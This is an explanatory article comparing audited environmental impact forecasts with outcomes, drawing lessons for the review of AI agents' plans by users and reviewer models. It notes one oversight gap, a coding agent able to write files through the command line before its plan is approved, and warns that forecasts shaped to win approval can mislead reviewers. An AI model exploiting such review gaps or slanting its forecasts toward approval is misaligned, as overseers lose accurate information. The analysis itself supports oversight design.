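# How accurate are consequence forecasts submitted for approval, and what follows for the review of AI plans?

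## What is a consequence forecast, and who checks it?

A consequence forecast is a statement, made before a decision, of what a proposed action will cause. Governments rely on these forecasts when deciding whether to permit mines, roads and dams. The proponent, the person or company seeking permission, describes the project and its expected effects, and a public body bases its decision largely on that description. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required written forecasts for major federal decisions since January 1970, and many other countries have since passed similar laws. The document is called an environmental impact statement, and the procedure around it is called environmental impact assessment (EIA).

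Since the 1980s, researchers have compared forecasts for finished projects with what happened. This work has recently become relevant to AI agents, which now also submit plans for approval. AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages. The reviewer of an agent's plan, like the reviewer of a road proposal, must judge something that has not happened yet, relying mostly on the claims of the party that wants to go ahead.

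### One environmental approval, step by step

Suppose a company wants to build a quarry road across federal land in the United States, and the road has to cross a trout stream. The rules that apply to this invented company are real.

The company applies to the agency that manages the land, and the agency decides how much forecasting the project needs. Title 42 of the U.S. Code, which holds the current text of NEPA, requires a full impact statement for a project with a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" on the environment. If the agency foresees no significant effect, or cannot tell, a shorter environmental assessment is enough. Some routine projects need neither because the agency has excluded their category in advance. To decide which applies, the agency may use any reliable data. It need not commission new research unless a reasoned choice among alternatives depends on it and the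 cost and delay are reasonable.

If the road needs the full statement, the next step is scoping, which means choosing the effects to study. The agency publishes a notice that it intends to prepare a statement, and the notice must ask the public to comment on impacts and alternatives. If the final list covers only trout, noise and truck traffic, no other effect gets a forecast.

Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *EIA Process*, a nine-step outline, places the baseline study directly after scoping. For the road, biologists count the trout before anyone moves any earth. Without that count, nobody can say later how much the road reduced the trout population. Specialists then estimate how much silt the construction will wash downstream and what the silt will do to the eggs. They might predict a loss of a quarter of the trout within five years.

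The company responds by promising mitigation, which means measures to prevent or reduce the harm. It will put up silt fences, install a wider culvert, and avoid digging in the spawning season. The specialists lower their estimate to 10%, and that figure goes into the statement. The estimate now depends on whether the company keeps its promises as well as on the biology of trout.

The statement's main text may run to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, and the agency normally has two years to finish it. The original text of the law, reproduced by the Bureau of Land Management, requires the responsible official to get comments from every federal agency with jurisdiction or special expertise, and to make the statement and those comments public. The statement then accompanies the proposal through the agency's own review.

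In the International Association for Impact Assessment's *Generalised EIA Process Flowchart*, a proponent whose project is not approved can redesign and resubmit it. If the forecast predicts harm, the agency must consider that harm but may still approve the road.

Follow-up takes place after approval and consists of monitoring and evaluating the project's actual effects, for example by counting the trout again. In the IAIA flowchart, information from the process feeds into future assessments so that forecasters can learn from earlier projects. This learning requires a prediction audit, which compares the forecast effects with the real ones. The forecast must also be precise enough to check, such as "10% fewer trout within five years" rather than "some effect on fish is possible".

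### Who writes the statement, who pays and who reads it

Consultants often write the statement, and the proponent often pays them. *NEPA's Forty Most Asked Questions* (1981), guidance from the U.S. Council on Environmental Quality, defines a "third party contract" as the preparation of impact statements by contractors whom the applicant pays. As a safeguard, the agency must select the firm, guide its work and evaluate the result independently, according to the legal handbook chapter *The NEPA Process*. For hydropower licences, section 797d of Title 16 of the U.S. Code lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission choose a contractor from its own list of qualified firms, and the contractor must sign a disclosure statement.

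Courts worried early about letting proponents write their own forecasts. The Environmental Law Reporter (1973) quotes a court that rejected this practice at the Federal Power Commission, which then licensed dams and power lines. The court thought it likely that an applicant's statement would rest on "self-serving assumptions", and it doubted that opponents had the money or expertise to expose them. But in 2023 Congress amended the U.S. Code to require agencies to set up procedures under which a project's sponsor may prepare the statement itself. The agency supervises the work, must evaluate the document independently and takes responsibility for its contents, so the protection this gives depends on how thoroughly the agency checks the statement.

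In *Who Reads Your NEPA Documents and Why?*, a guide for writers of these documents, Mattern (2014) says the readers include the senior officials who make the decision, technical reviewers, interest groups and the public. The officials may read the least. Gerrard (2009) observed in *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* that few upper-level officials get past the executive summary. Litigants have asked courts several times for permission to question officials under oath about whether they had read the statement behind a decision, but courts have rarely if ever agreed.

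Gerrard, an environmental lawyer who had worked on many such statements, nevertheless thought that they do good. He believed they most affect "the people who write them, not the people who read them", and he described two ways this happens. In the "near miss" effect, the project team learns early that its design would require a burdensome permit and changes the design while that is still cheap. In the "tourniquet" effect, the team finds that only one or two harmful effects keep the project from qualifying for a lighter procedure, and it removes them. By his account, the great majority of American projects pass review on a finding of no significant impact that mitigation has made possible.

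This is a practitioner's judgement, and he offered no measurements to support it. If he is right, a forecast can improve a project even if no senior official reads about it. But a proponent can also qualify for the lighter procedure by forecasting a smaller effect without changing the road, and it is hard to tell from the summary whether the road changed or only the forecast.

### How an AI agent's plan gets reviewed

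AI plan review means examining an AI agent's proposed actions and their expected effects before the agent carries them out. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe how an agent works: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools and passes on or holds back the model's proposed actions, so it is the natural place for a review.

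*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example from a Microsoft research prototype. An employee asks the agent to book a shuttle to work for the next day. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question. It then writes a plan as a list of plain-language steps and shows it in an editor. The employee corrects the booking link, clarifies the pick-up spot and presses a button to accept the plan. The agent starts to work in a web browser only after the employee accepts. The employee can interrupt, for instance to choose a different seat, and the agent calls the employee back to enter payment details and approve the booking. Afterwards, the employee can trace the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle.

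The forecast in this example is implied rather than written out as in an impact statement. The step "book the shuttle" implies a reserved seat and a charge to somebody's card, and the employee has to work out those consequences. Other designs make the forecast explicit. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes Veer, a system that checks web agents at points where an action could commit the user to something. For each predicted commitment, Veer records the outcome, the state of affairs before and after the action, what would cause the change, the evidence for expecting it and whether it is reversible. Whether the user authorised the commitment is a separate judgement. If the evidence is insufficient, Veer marks the decision as uncertain and gathers more before releasing the action. Veer's record for a single click has many of the parts of a good environmental forecast, including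 a baseline.

In the shuttle example, the employee gives approval twice. The employee first accepts the plan, a whole sequence of steps, before the agent has seen any of the pages it will have to deal with. A person approving a plan can see how the steps fit together but must guess at the circumstances. The employee later approves one action, the payment, when the price and time are on the screen. A person approving a single action has better evidence about it but may lose sight of the combined effect of all the actions.

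Commercial coding agents let users approve both whole plans and single actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, and that in ordinary sessions the software blocks changes to the user's code until the user approves. The user can accept the plan and let the agent work with fewer interruptions, accept it but check each edit, send the agent back to planning, or rewrite the plan by hand. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar screen, where the user can also comment on single lines. However, the block there covers only the agent's editing tools, so the agent can still write to files through the command line before the user has approved anything. For single actions, OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of its coding agent can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the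 rest of the session.

The reviewer can be a model instead of a person. On several of Anthropic's subscription plans, Claude Code starts by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a comparable arrangement at OpenAI. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and the network. Actions inside the sandbox get no review, but a separate reviewing agent decides whether Codex may act beyond it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the relevant earlier actions with their results, and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. After a refusal, Codex must find a materially safer way or ask the user, and three refusals in a row end its turn.

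A user can also decide what to allow before there is any plan to review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three approaches in an experiment: the user approves every action, a model reviews each action, or the user sets one of four standing rules beforehand. A standing rule that allows a kind of action resembles the categorical exclusions of environmental law, because someone judges a whole class harmless and no one forecasts the individual case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists further possibilities, such as agents that report their own uncertainty or flag irreversible actions.

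The reviews described above take place while the model is in use. Approving or rejecting a plan determines what happens to that plan but doesn't change the model. Developers can also train the model on approvals so that it produces more of what reviewers accept, and this may change its forecasts.

### Ten forecasts

Judging forecasts requires a few statistical terms, which can be defined with a small invented example. Ten companies each build a road across a trout stream. Each statement forecasts the share of trout that the stream will lose, and biologists later measure the loss. The agency counts a loss above 20% as harm.

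| Road | Forecast loss (%) | Actual loss (%) | Actual minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| B | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 14 | +9 |
| D | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| F | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| G | 5 | 13 | +8 |
| H | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| I | 10 | 17 | +7 |
| J | 15 | 27 | +12 |

The average forecast is 8.5% and the average loss is 13.5%. The 5-point difference is the bias, the average error in one direction. A reviewer who knew about the bias could remove it by adding 5 points to every forecast. Single forecasts would still miss by 3.4 points on average, some too high and some too low. This remaining error is called scatter, and no uniform correction can remove it.

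Only road J did harm, so the base rate of harm, its frequency across all comparable cases, is one in ten. J's forecast was much too low, but it was still the highest. Ranking J highest is an example of discrimination, the ability of forecasts to tell cases that will go well from those that will not.

Now suppose the statements give only a verdict, without a percentage. Every forecast is below 20%, so every verdict is "no harm". Nine of the ten are correct, and the tenth misses the only harm that occurred. This 90% accuracy doesn't show that the forecaster is competent, because someone who had never visited a stream could have written the same verdicts. A reviewer who receives an eleventh statement with the same verdict should still put the chance of harm at about one in ten, as they would have before reading it.

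Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives each of the ten roads a 10% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated, since one in ten did harm, but does not discriminate at all. Another gives roads I and J a 50% chance each and the other eight no chance. These forecasts are also calibrated, since one of the two did harm, and they show the reviewer which roads to examine. A third forecaster gives J 5% and the rest 1% each, which ranks the roads correctly but makes the probabilities far too low. With only ten cases, any of these results could be luck. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference website by meteorologists, warns that small samples are a particular problem with rare events. It also separates a forecast's quality from its value to a decision-maker. For example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season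 is of high quality but little use to anyone.

When an event is rare, a forecaster can achieve high accuracy by always predicting that it won't happen. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, describes the case of John Finley, an American sergeant who in the 1880s forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions. Finley claimed that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Gilbert pointed out in 1884 that Finley would have been correct 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast no tornado. Finley's forecasts were still more informative than that, because a tornado followed 28 of the 100 times he predicted one and only 23 of the 2,703 times he did not.

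## How often did environmental predictions come true?

Most of Finley's 96.6% came from days on which he correctly predicted no tornado. The results of audits of environmental statements also depend heavily on what the auditors count as a success. In a UK audit of 865 predictions, about 79% of those the auditors could check were accurate or nearly so. In an American audit with a stricter standard, the figure was 30%. The gap probably has more to do with how the auditors counted than with how skilled the forecasters were.

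Audits of this kind are rare. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, knows of only a handful of studies that tried to verify predictions and describes their results as mixed. *From Prediction to Performance*, IAIA's outline of a session for its 2027 conference, still invites case studies that compare outcomes with predictions.

### Twenty-eight projects in the UK

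Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 28 UK projects that had received planning permission. They checked 865 predictions from the projects' environmental statements, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could judge 488 of the predictions, and rated 383 of these accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not judge the other 377, mainly because data was missing, the prediction was vague or ambiguous, or the answer depended on the date of the check.

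The auditors could check 488 of the 865 predictions, and they judged 383 of those successful. That is a success rate of 78.5%, which they report as 79%. The 383 confirmed predictions are 44% of all the predictions.

The true success rate for all 865 predictions could be anywhere from 44% to 88%. It would be 44% if all 377 unjudged predictions were wrong (383 of 865) and 88% if they were all right (760 of 865). If half of them were right, it would be about 66%. Quoting 79% as the accuracy of UK statements in general assumes that the unjudged predictions came true as often as the judged ones.

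There is some reason to assume that the unjudged predictions came true as often as the judged ones, since data can go missing for reasons unrelated to the prediction. A council that can't afford to count fish, for example, will have no data whether the fish are thriving or dying. But auditors can mostly check things that are easy to measure, such as traffic, which may also be easier to predict than how a wetland will respond. If so, the unjudged predictions did worse than the judged ones, and the true rate is below 79%.

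The assumption hardly makes sense for the vague predictions, because no amount of data would settle whether "some disturbance to wildlife is possible" came true. A planning officer who wants to know what share of a new statement's predictions will later be shown to be correct should therefore start from 44%.

The 865 predictions are also weaker evidence than 865 independent ones would be. They came from only 28 projects, an average of about 31 each, and predictions for the same project often share a baseline survey, a team of consultants and assumptions about the design. If one of those was wrong, several predictions probably failed together.

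*Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) had earlier reported preliminary results from eight UK projects. Of their 366 predictions, 57% were auditable, and nearly three-quarters of those were accurate. Accurate predictions therefore made up a little over 40% of the total, close to the 44% in the later audit. This agreement adds little confidence because Dipper worked on both audits and the eight projects were probably an early part of the same research. In the earlier results, 78% of the predictions were qualitative, meaning that they described an effect in words without giving its size.

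### Why so much data was missing

Auditing a prediction requires measurements taken after the decision, and many environmental statements contain no plan to collect them. *Introduction to environmental impact assessment*, a British textbook, reports a survey of almost 700 UK statements and summaries of statements, of which only about 30% mentioned monitoring the project's impacts. But when researchers contacted the planning authorities for 17 projects whose statements had proposed monitoring, they found that the statements understated the amount actually done by about 30% on average. Planning conditions and pollution licences may have required some of the extra monitoring.

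Even where the law provides for monitoring, the reviewer may not control the data. In *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process*, Ahammed (2007) used case studies, surveys and interviews to score the arrangements in three Australian states against 51 criteria. South Australia failed 39, Western Australia 28 and New South Wales 26. Regulators in all three states relied heavily on proponents for information about how their own projects were performing. The criteria assess the monitoring system, so the scores are not evidence that proponents hid bad results. But a company has little reason to look for evidence that its forecast was wrong, and an auditor working years later can use only the data that someone chose to collect.

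Finnish road projects give a rough count of how many projects drop out between assessment and follow-up. Between 1994 and 2007, the national road administration planned 50 projects that needed an environmental assessment. Forty-six reached a completed statement, and 43 of those statements proposed some follow-up. By 2008, only 13 roads were at least partly open, and follow-up had begun on seven. Many of the others had not been built yet, so neglect explains only part of the missing follow-up. Where follow-up did take place, it could be narrow. On one stretch, it consisted only of counting birds in a valuable habitat, which cannot test the statement's predictions about noise or groundwater.

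Newer projects still have these gaps. In 2018 and 2019, researchers compared the predictions for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in south-west England, with what happened in the first two and a half years of main construction. They found good public data on traffic, health services and community safety, fragmented data on workers' housing, and no public data on many effects on the natural environment. The predictions about jobs, transport and community effects were largely accurate, but the researchers reached no verdict on those about the biophysical environment.

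Hinkley Point also shows that the verdict on a prediction can depend on when it is checked. Most of the predictions about where workers would live were for the peak of construction, which had not yet arrived, and the statement gave no figures for earlier years. The researchers could see that workers were concentrating in one town more than expected, but could not tell whether the prediction for the peak would prove wrong.

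### Predictions too vague to fail

UK auditors set many vague predictions aside, but a 1987 American audit included them, so its results show how much difference they make. The auditor compared 239 forecast impacts with the outcomes, using 29 impact statements chosen to represent American practice. Only 30% of the impacts were close to their forecasts without qualification. Almost as many were rated "accurate" mainly because the forecast was so vague. Relatively few were plainly wrong.

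A reader could fairly report this result as a success rate of 30%, or of nearly 60% if vague forecasts get credit. Few forecasts were wrong, but that is weak evidence of skill. A forecast that a road "may affect" the trout in a stream is right whether the stream loses 2% of its trout or 60%. An official who approved the road expecting little damage cannot tell from the forecast's accuracy whether that expectation was right.

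The forecasts for the Finnish roads were similar. Researchers examined eight road projects in detail, seven from the group described above and one pilot from before the law took effect. The statements often predicted only whether an effect would be positive or negative, and the follow-up reports usually did not compare their results with the predictions. When the researchers made the comparison themselves in a 2015 study, the predicted direction was often right. In several cases the statement predicted harm and the follow-up reported none, and in one case a predicted harm to the local community turned out to be a benefit. For one project, the statement predicted that some effects would be both positive and negative. The follow-up report described them as positive, but almost any result would have fit the prediction.

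Getting the direction of an effect right is also an easy test, since anyone could guess that a new main road will harm the forest it cuts through and improve traffic. The study did not check whether the forecasters did better than such guesses. In most of the eight projects, the developer was mainly responsible for organising the follow-up, usually through consultants, so the party that made the forecast also supplied much of the evidence for judging it.

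### How close is close enough?

The world's first national audit of environmental predictions covered Australia and was published in 1991. Earlier audits had covered the 29 American statements and four British ones, which a team at the University of Aberdeen examined. Many statements in the Australian documents were vague, so the auditor selected only predictions that were quantified, critical to the project and scientifically testable. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points.

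This 44% is the average accuracy of the individual predictions, each of which could be partly accurate, and not the share of predictions that came true. A simple score of this kind divides the smaller of the forecast and the outcome by the larger, so a perfect forecast scores 100%. If a statement forecasts a 15% loss of trout and the loss is 27%, the score is 15 ÷ 27, or 56%. On such a scale, a score of 44% means that the outcome was about 2.3 times the forecast, or the reverse.

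The Australian auditor also compared predictions by whether the impact turned out worse than expected. Accuracy averaged 33% (standard error 9 points) when it did, and 53% (standard error 6 points) when the impact was as expected or milder. The auditor reported the difference as statistically significant at the 5% level. The margin is not large, since the 20-point gap is slightly less than twice its standard error of about 11 points. The result suggests that predictions that underestimated the harm were further off than the rest, but a few different projects in the sample could have weakened it considerably.

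For the ten invented trout streams from the previous section, measured accuracy can range from 0% to 100%, depending on what the forecasts claim and how they are scored. If each forecast had said only that the road would reduce the number of trout, all ten would have been right. If each had said that the loss would stay below 20%, nine would have been right. Dividing the smaller of the predicted and actual losses by the larger gives an average score of 62%. The Hinkley Point researchers counted a prediction as accurate if the measured quantity came within 10% of it. None of the ten forecasts meets that standard, since even the best three missed by a fifth.

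Some researchers measure the size of the errors instead of counting right and wrong predictions. Graham Wood (1999), who was not among the auditors of the 28 UK projects, calculated the difference between predicted and monitored impacts across each site in three case studies. This shows where a method goes wrong and by how much. Other researchers test whether forecasts rank sites in the right order. Lintott, Richardson and colleagues, in *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties*, compared the assessed risk to bats at 29 wind farm sites with later estimates of deaths. They found a rank correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

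### Counting impacts instead of predictions

Two audits from Western Australia raise a different objection, that the accuracy of predictions may be a poor guide to what happened to the environment. In *Environmental auditing*, Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders (1992) studied artificial waterway developments in the state, checking whether developers had kept to the conditions of approval, whether the predictions were accurate and whether the assessment procedure worked as a whole. The results on compliance and accuracy were encouraging, but they again lacked the monitoring data to follow up many predictions.

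*EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance* (Morrison-Saunders, 1996) explains why the accuracy rating was a poor guide to the outcome. When no impact occurs, a prediction of no impact raises the accuracy score and a prediction of an impact lowers it, although the environment may be in the same condition in both cases.

Some predictions don't come true because the developer acts to prevent the impact. Morrison-Saunders recorded 340 predictions at six Western Australian projects. About 38% had a corresponding impact, 44% did not, and 18% could not be checked for lack of information. Of the roughly 150 predictions without an impact, about a third concerned something that the developer had prevented by managing the project differently. If a statement warns that a plant will produce bad smells, and the company responds by installing better equipment, the warning was useful.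 But an auditor who only compares the warning with the air outside the plant will record a false prediction.

Conversely, repairs can make a wrong prediction look accurate. The developer of a dam on a seasonal brook predicted that lampreys, which swim up from the sea to spawn, would get past the seven-metre wall by travelling over land, and proposed to keep suitable vegetation beside it. The shape of the wall and the landscaping around it blocked them. The managers saw the failure, filled cracks, smoothed sharp corners and laid a mesh to guide the animals, and later monitoring showed that this worked. An auditor who visited only after the repairs might well have rated the original prediction accurate.

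A simple count also gives every prediction the same weight. In the six projects, 32% of the predictions were unrelated to any issue that decision-makers had identified as significant. Morrison-Saunders warns that a statement could correctly predict many minor, reversible effects, miss one major, permanent effect, and still score highly. The percentages from the UK and American audits cannot rule this out because they do not weight predictions by the damage at stake.

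Morrison-Saunders therefore also started from the 75 impacts that had occurred at the six projects and checked whether the statements had predicted them. The statements had predicted 57% accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the remaining 14% were unexpected. A count of how many predictions came true would leave out the unexpected impacts, because the statements made no predictions about them. The 57% is a share of actual impacts, so it is not directly comparable with the 79% from the UK. It is also a rough figure because the sample is small.

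### The audits compared

| Audit | Material | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987 | 239 forecast impacts from 29 statements | Closeness to the outcome, with vague forecasts kept in | 30% clearly close; almost as many accurate mainly through vagueness |
| Australia, 1991 | Quantified, critical and testable predictions | Average accuracy of the predictions | 44% on average |
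| Western Australia, 1992 | Artificial waterways | Accuracy of each prediction | Encouraging, but many predictions unchecked |
| Western Australia, 1996 | 75 actual impacts at 6 projects | Whether the statement had predicted the impact | 57% accurately, 29% inaccurately, 14% unexpected |
| UK, 1998 | 366 predictions from 8 projects | Accuracy of auditable predictions | Nearly 75% of the 57% that were auditable |
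| UK, 2000 | 865 predictions from 28 projects | Accurate or nearly accurate | 79% of auditable predictions, 44% of all |
| Finland, 2015 | 8 road projects | Mostly the direction of the effect | Direction often right |
| Hinkley Point C, 2018–19 | Six areas of impact at one site | Within 10% for quantities | Good on jobs, transport and community; mixed on housing; no verdict on nature |

The audits treated vague predictions differently, which explains part of the spread in their results. The American auditor left them in and rated many of them accurate, the UK auditors put many among the predictions they could not judge, and the Australian auditor never selected them. If the American count excluded forecasts rated accurate mainly because they were vague, the share that were clearly close would rise from 30% to a little over 40%. The remaining gap with the UK's 79% may come from how success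 was defined, since the UK figure includes predictions that were only nearly accurate, while the American 30% includes only those that were close without qualification.

An audit's result also depends on the kinds of effect it covers. An audit mostly of traffic and employment predictions can produce a different result from one mostly of predictions about water pollution at mines, even if the forecasters are equally good. An overall percentage combines these effects in whatever proportions the statements happened to contain. The Australian audit included only quantified and critical predictions, which makes its sample more relevant to a decision but less typical of the documents, most of which consisted of statements that nobody could test.

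The studies also chose their projects differently. The American auditor aimed for a representative cross-section of statements. The Finnish researchers studied roads because they expected good practice there, and they picked roads with some follow-up. A developer who pays for years of monitoring may also have taken more care over the forecast, so forecasts for the average road project could be less accurate than the Finnish results suggest.

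Projects also change between the forecast and construction. *Offshore Wind Farm Cumulative Effects Assessments* compares the original assessments of 12 offshore wind farms with what the developers built. Work on the foundations began an average of 6.5 years after the assessment, and the technology had often advanced by then. On average, the developers installed 49% of the turbines and 12% of the piles that the assessments had covered. Hammering piles into the seabed is noisy, and the piling generally took less time than predicted. An auditor who compared only the total disturbance with the forecast would find a large error, but most of it could come from the number of piles. To learn whether the specialists understood how noise affects marine animals, the auditor would have to recalculate the forecast for the wind farm as built.

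Every project in these audits went ahead. If a forecast was so alarming that the authorities refused a mine or the company abandoned it, nobody can check whether the predicted damage would have occurred. The audits therefore show how accurate forecasts were for approved projects, but not how often the most pessimistic forecasts would have come true.

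## Which predictions failed most, and in which direction?

An overall accuracy rate can hide one kind of prediction that usually fails. Statements for large American metal mines repeatedly predicted that mitigation would keep nearby water clean, but most of the mines in the main study polluted it. In British Columbia, coal mines produced far fewer jobs and paid much less tax than their companies had forecast. Both errors, an understated harm and an overstated benefit, made the projects look better to the officials deciding on them.

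### Twenty-five American metal mines

Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, identified 183 large American mines for gold, copper and other metals from 1975 onward. NEPA applied to 137 of them. The researchers spent about 16 months collecting documents and obtained 104 impact statements and shorter assessments, which covered 71 mines. They chose 25 of these mines and compared the water quality forecasts with later measurements.

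Metal mines can pollute water in several ways. In acid drainage, rock that contains sulphide minerals forms acid when exposed to air and water, and the acid dissolves metals out of the rock. Many gold mines also use cyanide to extract the gold. Tailings, the ground-up waste left after processing, sit behind embankments, often on a liner meant to stop leaks.

The documents generally contain two forecasts of water quality, one without mitigation and one that assumes the mitigation works. The researchers rated each forecast impact as low, moderate or high, where "low" meant the water would stay within legal quality standards.

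Nearly all the documents forecast acceptable water quality once mitigation was in place. But at 19 of the 25 mines, mining pushed pollutants above the standards in streams or groundwater. At two more, pollutants exceeded the standards but may have done so before mining began. Only four mines had no breach, and three of those were in the California desert.

| Where mining caused a breach | Mines | Low impact forecast without mitigation | Low impact forecast with mitigation |
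|---|---|---|---|
| Surface water | 15 of 25 | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Groundwater | 13 of 25 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The forecasts without mitigation look much better in this table, but the comparison is unfair because it covers only mines that polluted the water, where the more pessimistic forecast is very unlikely to do worse. A fair test must also include the seven mines where surface water stayed within the standards. (The researchers had no surface-water data for the other three.) The next table includes them, using the study's ratings for individual mines. Where a mine had several documents, the table uses the most pessimistic rating it ever received, which changes some of the counts by one.

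| Most pessimistic rating | Surface-water breaches, by forecast without mitigation | Surface-water breaches, by forecast with mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 of 6 mines | 10 of 17 mines |
| Moderate or high | 9 of 12 mines | 3 of 3 mines |
| No rating | 3 of 4 mines | 2 of 2 mines |

Of these 22 mines, 15 (68%) had a breach. Among the mines with a low forecast that assumed mitigation, 59% did, so such a forecast gave officials little more reassurance than the base rate did. The forecasts without mitigation were somewhat more informative, since 75% of the mines rated moderate or high had a breach, compared with 50% of those rated low. With so few mines, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

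### What the mitigation achieved

The best test of mitigation comes from mines where the forecast depended on it. At nine mines with known results, the documents rated the risk to surface water as moderate or high without mitigation and low with it. Six of the nine later breached the standards. Two of the other three were desert mines with no permanent stream on site.

Kuipers and colleagues found that no mine had run field or laboratory studies to measure how much its mitigation would improve the water. The forecasts appeared to rest on unstated assumptions or professional judgement. The mitigation may still have done some good, because nobody knows how bad the pollution would have been without it, but it did much less than predicted.

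The researchers also looked for the causes of the failures and found that mitigation had failed at 16 of the 25 mines. At nine of these, a liner leaked, an embankment failed or tailings spilled. At 11 mines the specialists had misjudged the chemistry of the rock, and at six they had misjudged how much water there was or where it would flow. Several mines had more than one of these problems.

Before the Golden Sunlight mine in Montana opened, a laboratory test for the 1981 statement indicated that the ore could produce acid. The statement dismissed the result because the laboratory had ground the sample very finely and because earlier mining on the site had not led to acid drainage. The designers also expected the tailings pond to release practically nothing. But acid drainage developed, the original clay liner and a later synthetic one both leaked, and cyanide and copper reached wells downhill.

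At Grouse Creek in Idaho, the mine's 1992 document mentioned capturing and treating contaminated groundwater as a fallback, but the forecast assumed that this would not be needed. The company did not install the equipment at that stage and relied instead on a drain under the tailings. The drain did not work, and contamination began reaching water beyond the site in 1995. The company later added the capture and treatment system, which worked, and monitoring had detected no effect on surface water since 2001.

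The forecasts for the Zortman and Landusky mine in Montana assumed that the company would dig only oxidised ore, which produces little acid. Nobody tested the rock for the 1979 statements. The company then built dikes and foundations in stream valleys from rock that turned out to contain sulphides. The designers had also planned for a storm expected once in 100 years, but at least four larger storms came within 25 years. If the estimate had been right and the storms were independent, the chance of that would have been less than one in 5,000. Regulators expect the mine to produce acid for thousands of years, according to *Predicting Water Quality Problems at Hardrock Mines* (Septoff, 2006), a summary for lay readers.

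Ratings such as "low" and "high" don't show how large an error was, but the Flambeau mine in Wisconsin had numerical forecasts. The company planned to refill the pit with waste rock after mining, and the original impact statement used a model to predict the chemistry of the water in the refilled pit. The highest measurements after mining were 1.25 times the forecast for sulphate, about 30 times for iron and about 45 times for copper. The nearby river showed no observable change, although the sampling points may have missed some of the mine's discharge. A forecast can therefore badly underestimate pollution at its source and still be right, at least for a time, about the effect on a nearby river.

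### Acid drainage

Nine of the 25 mines had developed acid drainage by the time of the study. The first documents for five of them had forecast a low potential for it, and those for three others had given no information. The first document for the ninth, Greens Creek in Alaska, had forecast a moderate potential, and a later one forecast a low potential at a new waste site there.

The study's summary table lists all eight of the other mines as having predicted a low potential for acid drainage. Septoff goes further and writes that 89% of the mines that developed acid drainage had predicted that they would not. That is a fair description of five of the nine mines (56%). The statements for the other three didn't address acid drainage potential, a different fault that may need a different remedy.

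These figures, too, start from the mines where problems occurred. When mines are grouped by forecast instead, six of the 18 whose documents forecast a low potential for acid drainage at some stage had developed it. Of the 11 mines rated moderate or high at some stage, six had no acid drainage yet. Predictions of acid drainage therefore erred in both directions, unlike predictions of how mitigation would affect streams.

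Some of the 12 apparent successes may not last, because acid can take years or decades to appear. At Greens Creek, a 2003 statement predicted that the tailings would produce acid in 10 to 33 years by one method and in 500 years by another. Metal-rich water was already seeping out of the tailings, the waste rock or both.

### A forecast that approval required

The forecasts that included mitigation were so alike partly because the approval procedure discouraged any other forecast. Maest, Kuipers and colleagues (2006) explain that an agency could not approve a mine unless its statement forecast acceptable water quality (*Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, a conference paper from an earlier stage of the work). Of the 25 mines in the final study, only McLaughlin in California forecast more than a low impact on surface water from the start. Thompson Creek in Idaho did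 so only in later documents, as did Zortman and Landusky, which had already polluted the water by then.

An exception to this requirement provides a rough test. After mining ends, an open pit often fills with water, and in some states that water does not legally count as the state's, so an agency there can approve a mine even if the statement forecasts a polluted pit. The conference paper lists ratings for 24 mines, a slightly different group from the final 25. With mitigation included, the forecasts were above "low" for surface water at four of the 22 mines with a rating, and for pit water at eight of 12.

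The specialists' forecasts were much less favorable for pits than for streams, so general optimism does not explain them. Part of the difference probably reflects a real difference in pollution, since pit water lies against freshly exposed rock and stream water does not. But the gap is large, as we would expect if the specialists were more willing to forecast pollution where doing so could not block the mine.

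When a specialist's first draft forecasts a breach, the company can add liners and treatment until the design complies, as the law intends, or the specialist can assume that the existing measures will work better. Either change can bring the forecast down to "low", and the finished statement reads the same. The study doesn't show how often each happened, because honest engineers who overrated their liners would have produced the same results as consultants under pressure.

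Forecasts that are nearly always the same cannot help a reviewer tell which mines are more likely to breach standards, so the reviewer needs other evidence. Kuipers and colleagues checked whether each mine was close to surface water or discharged into it, and whether its rock had a moderate or high potential to release acid or other contaminants. Where both were true, 11 of 13 mines breached the surface-water standards, and ten of those 11 had been forecast to comply. Among the other mines with known results, four of nine breached the standards. This check separated the mines better than the official forecasts did. However, the researchers already knew the results when they devised it, and some of the ratings came from documents written after problems had appeared, so it would probably do less well on new mines.

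### The study's limits and the industry's response

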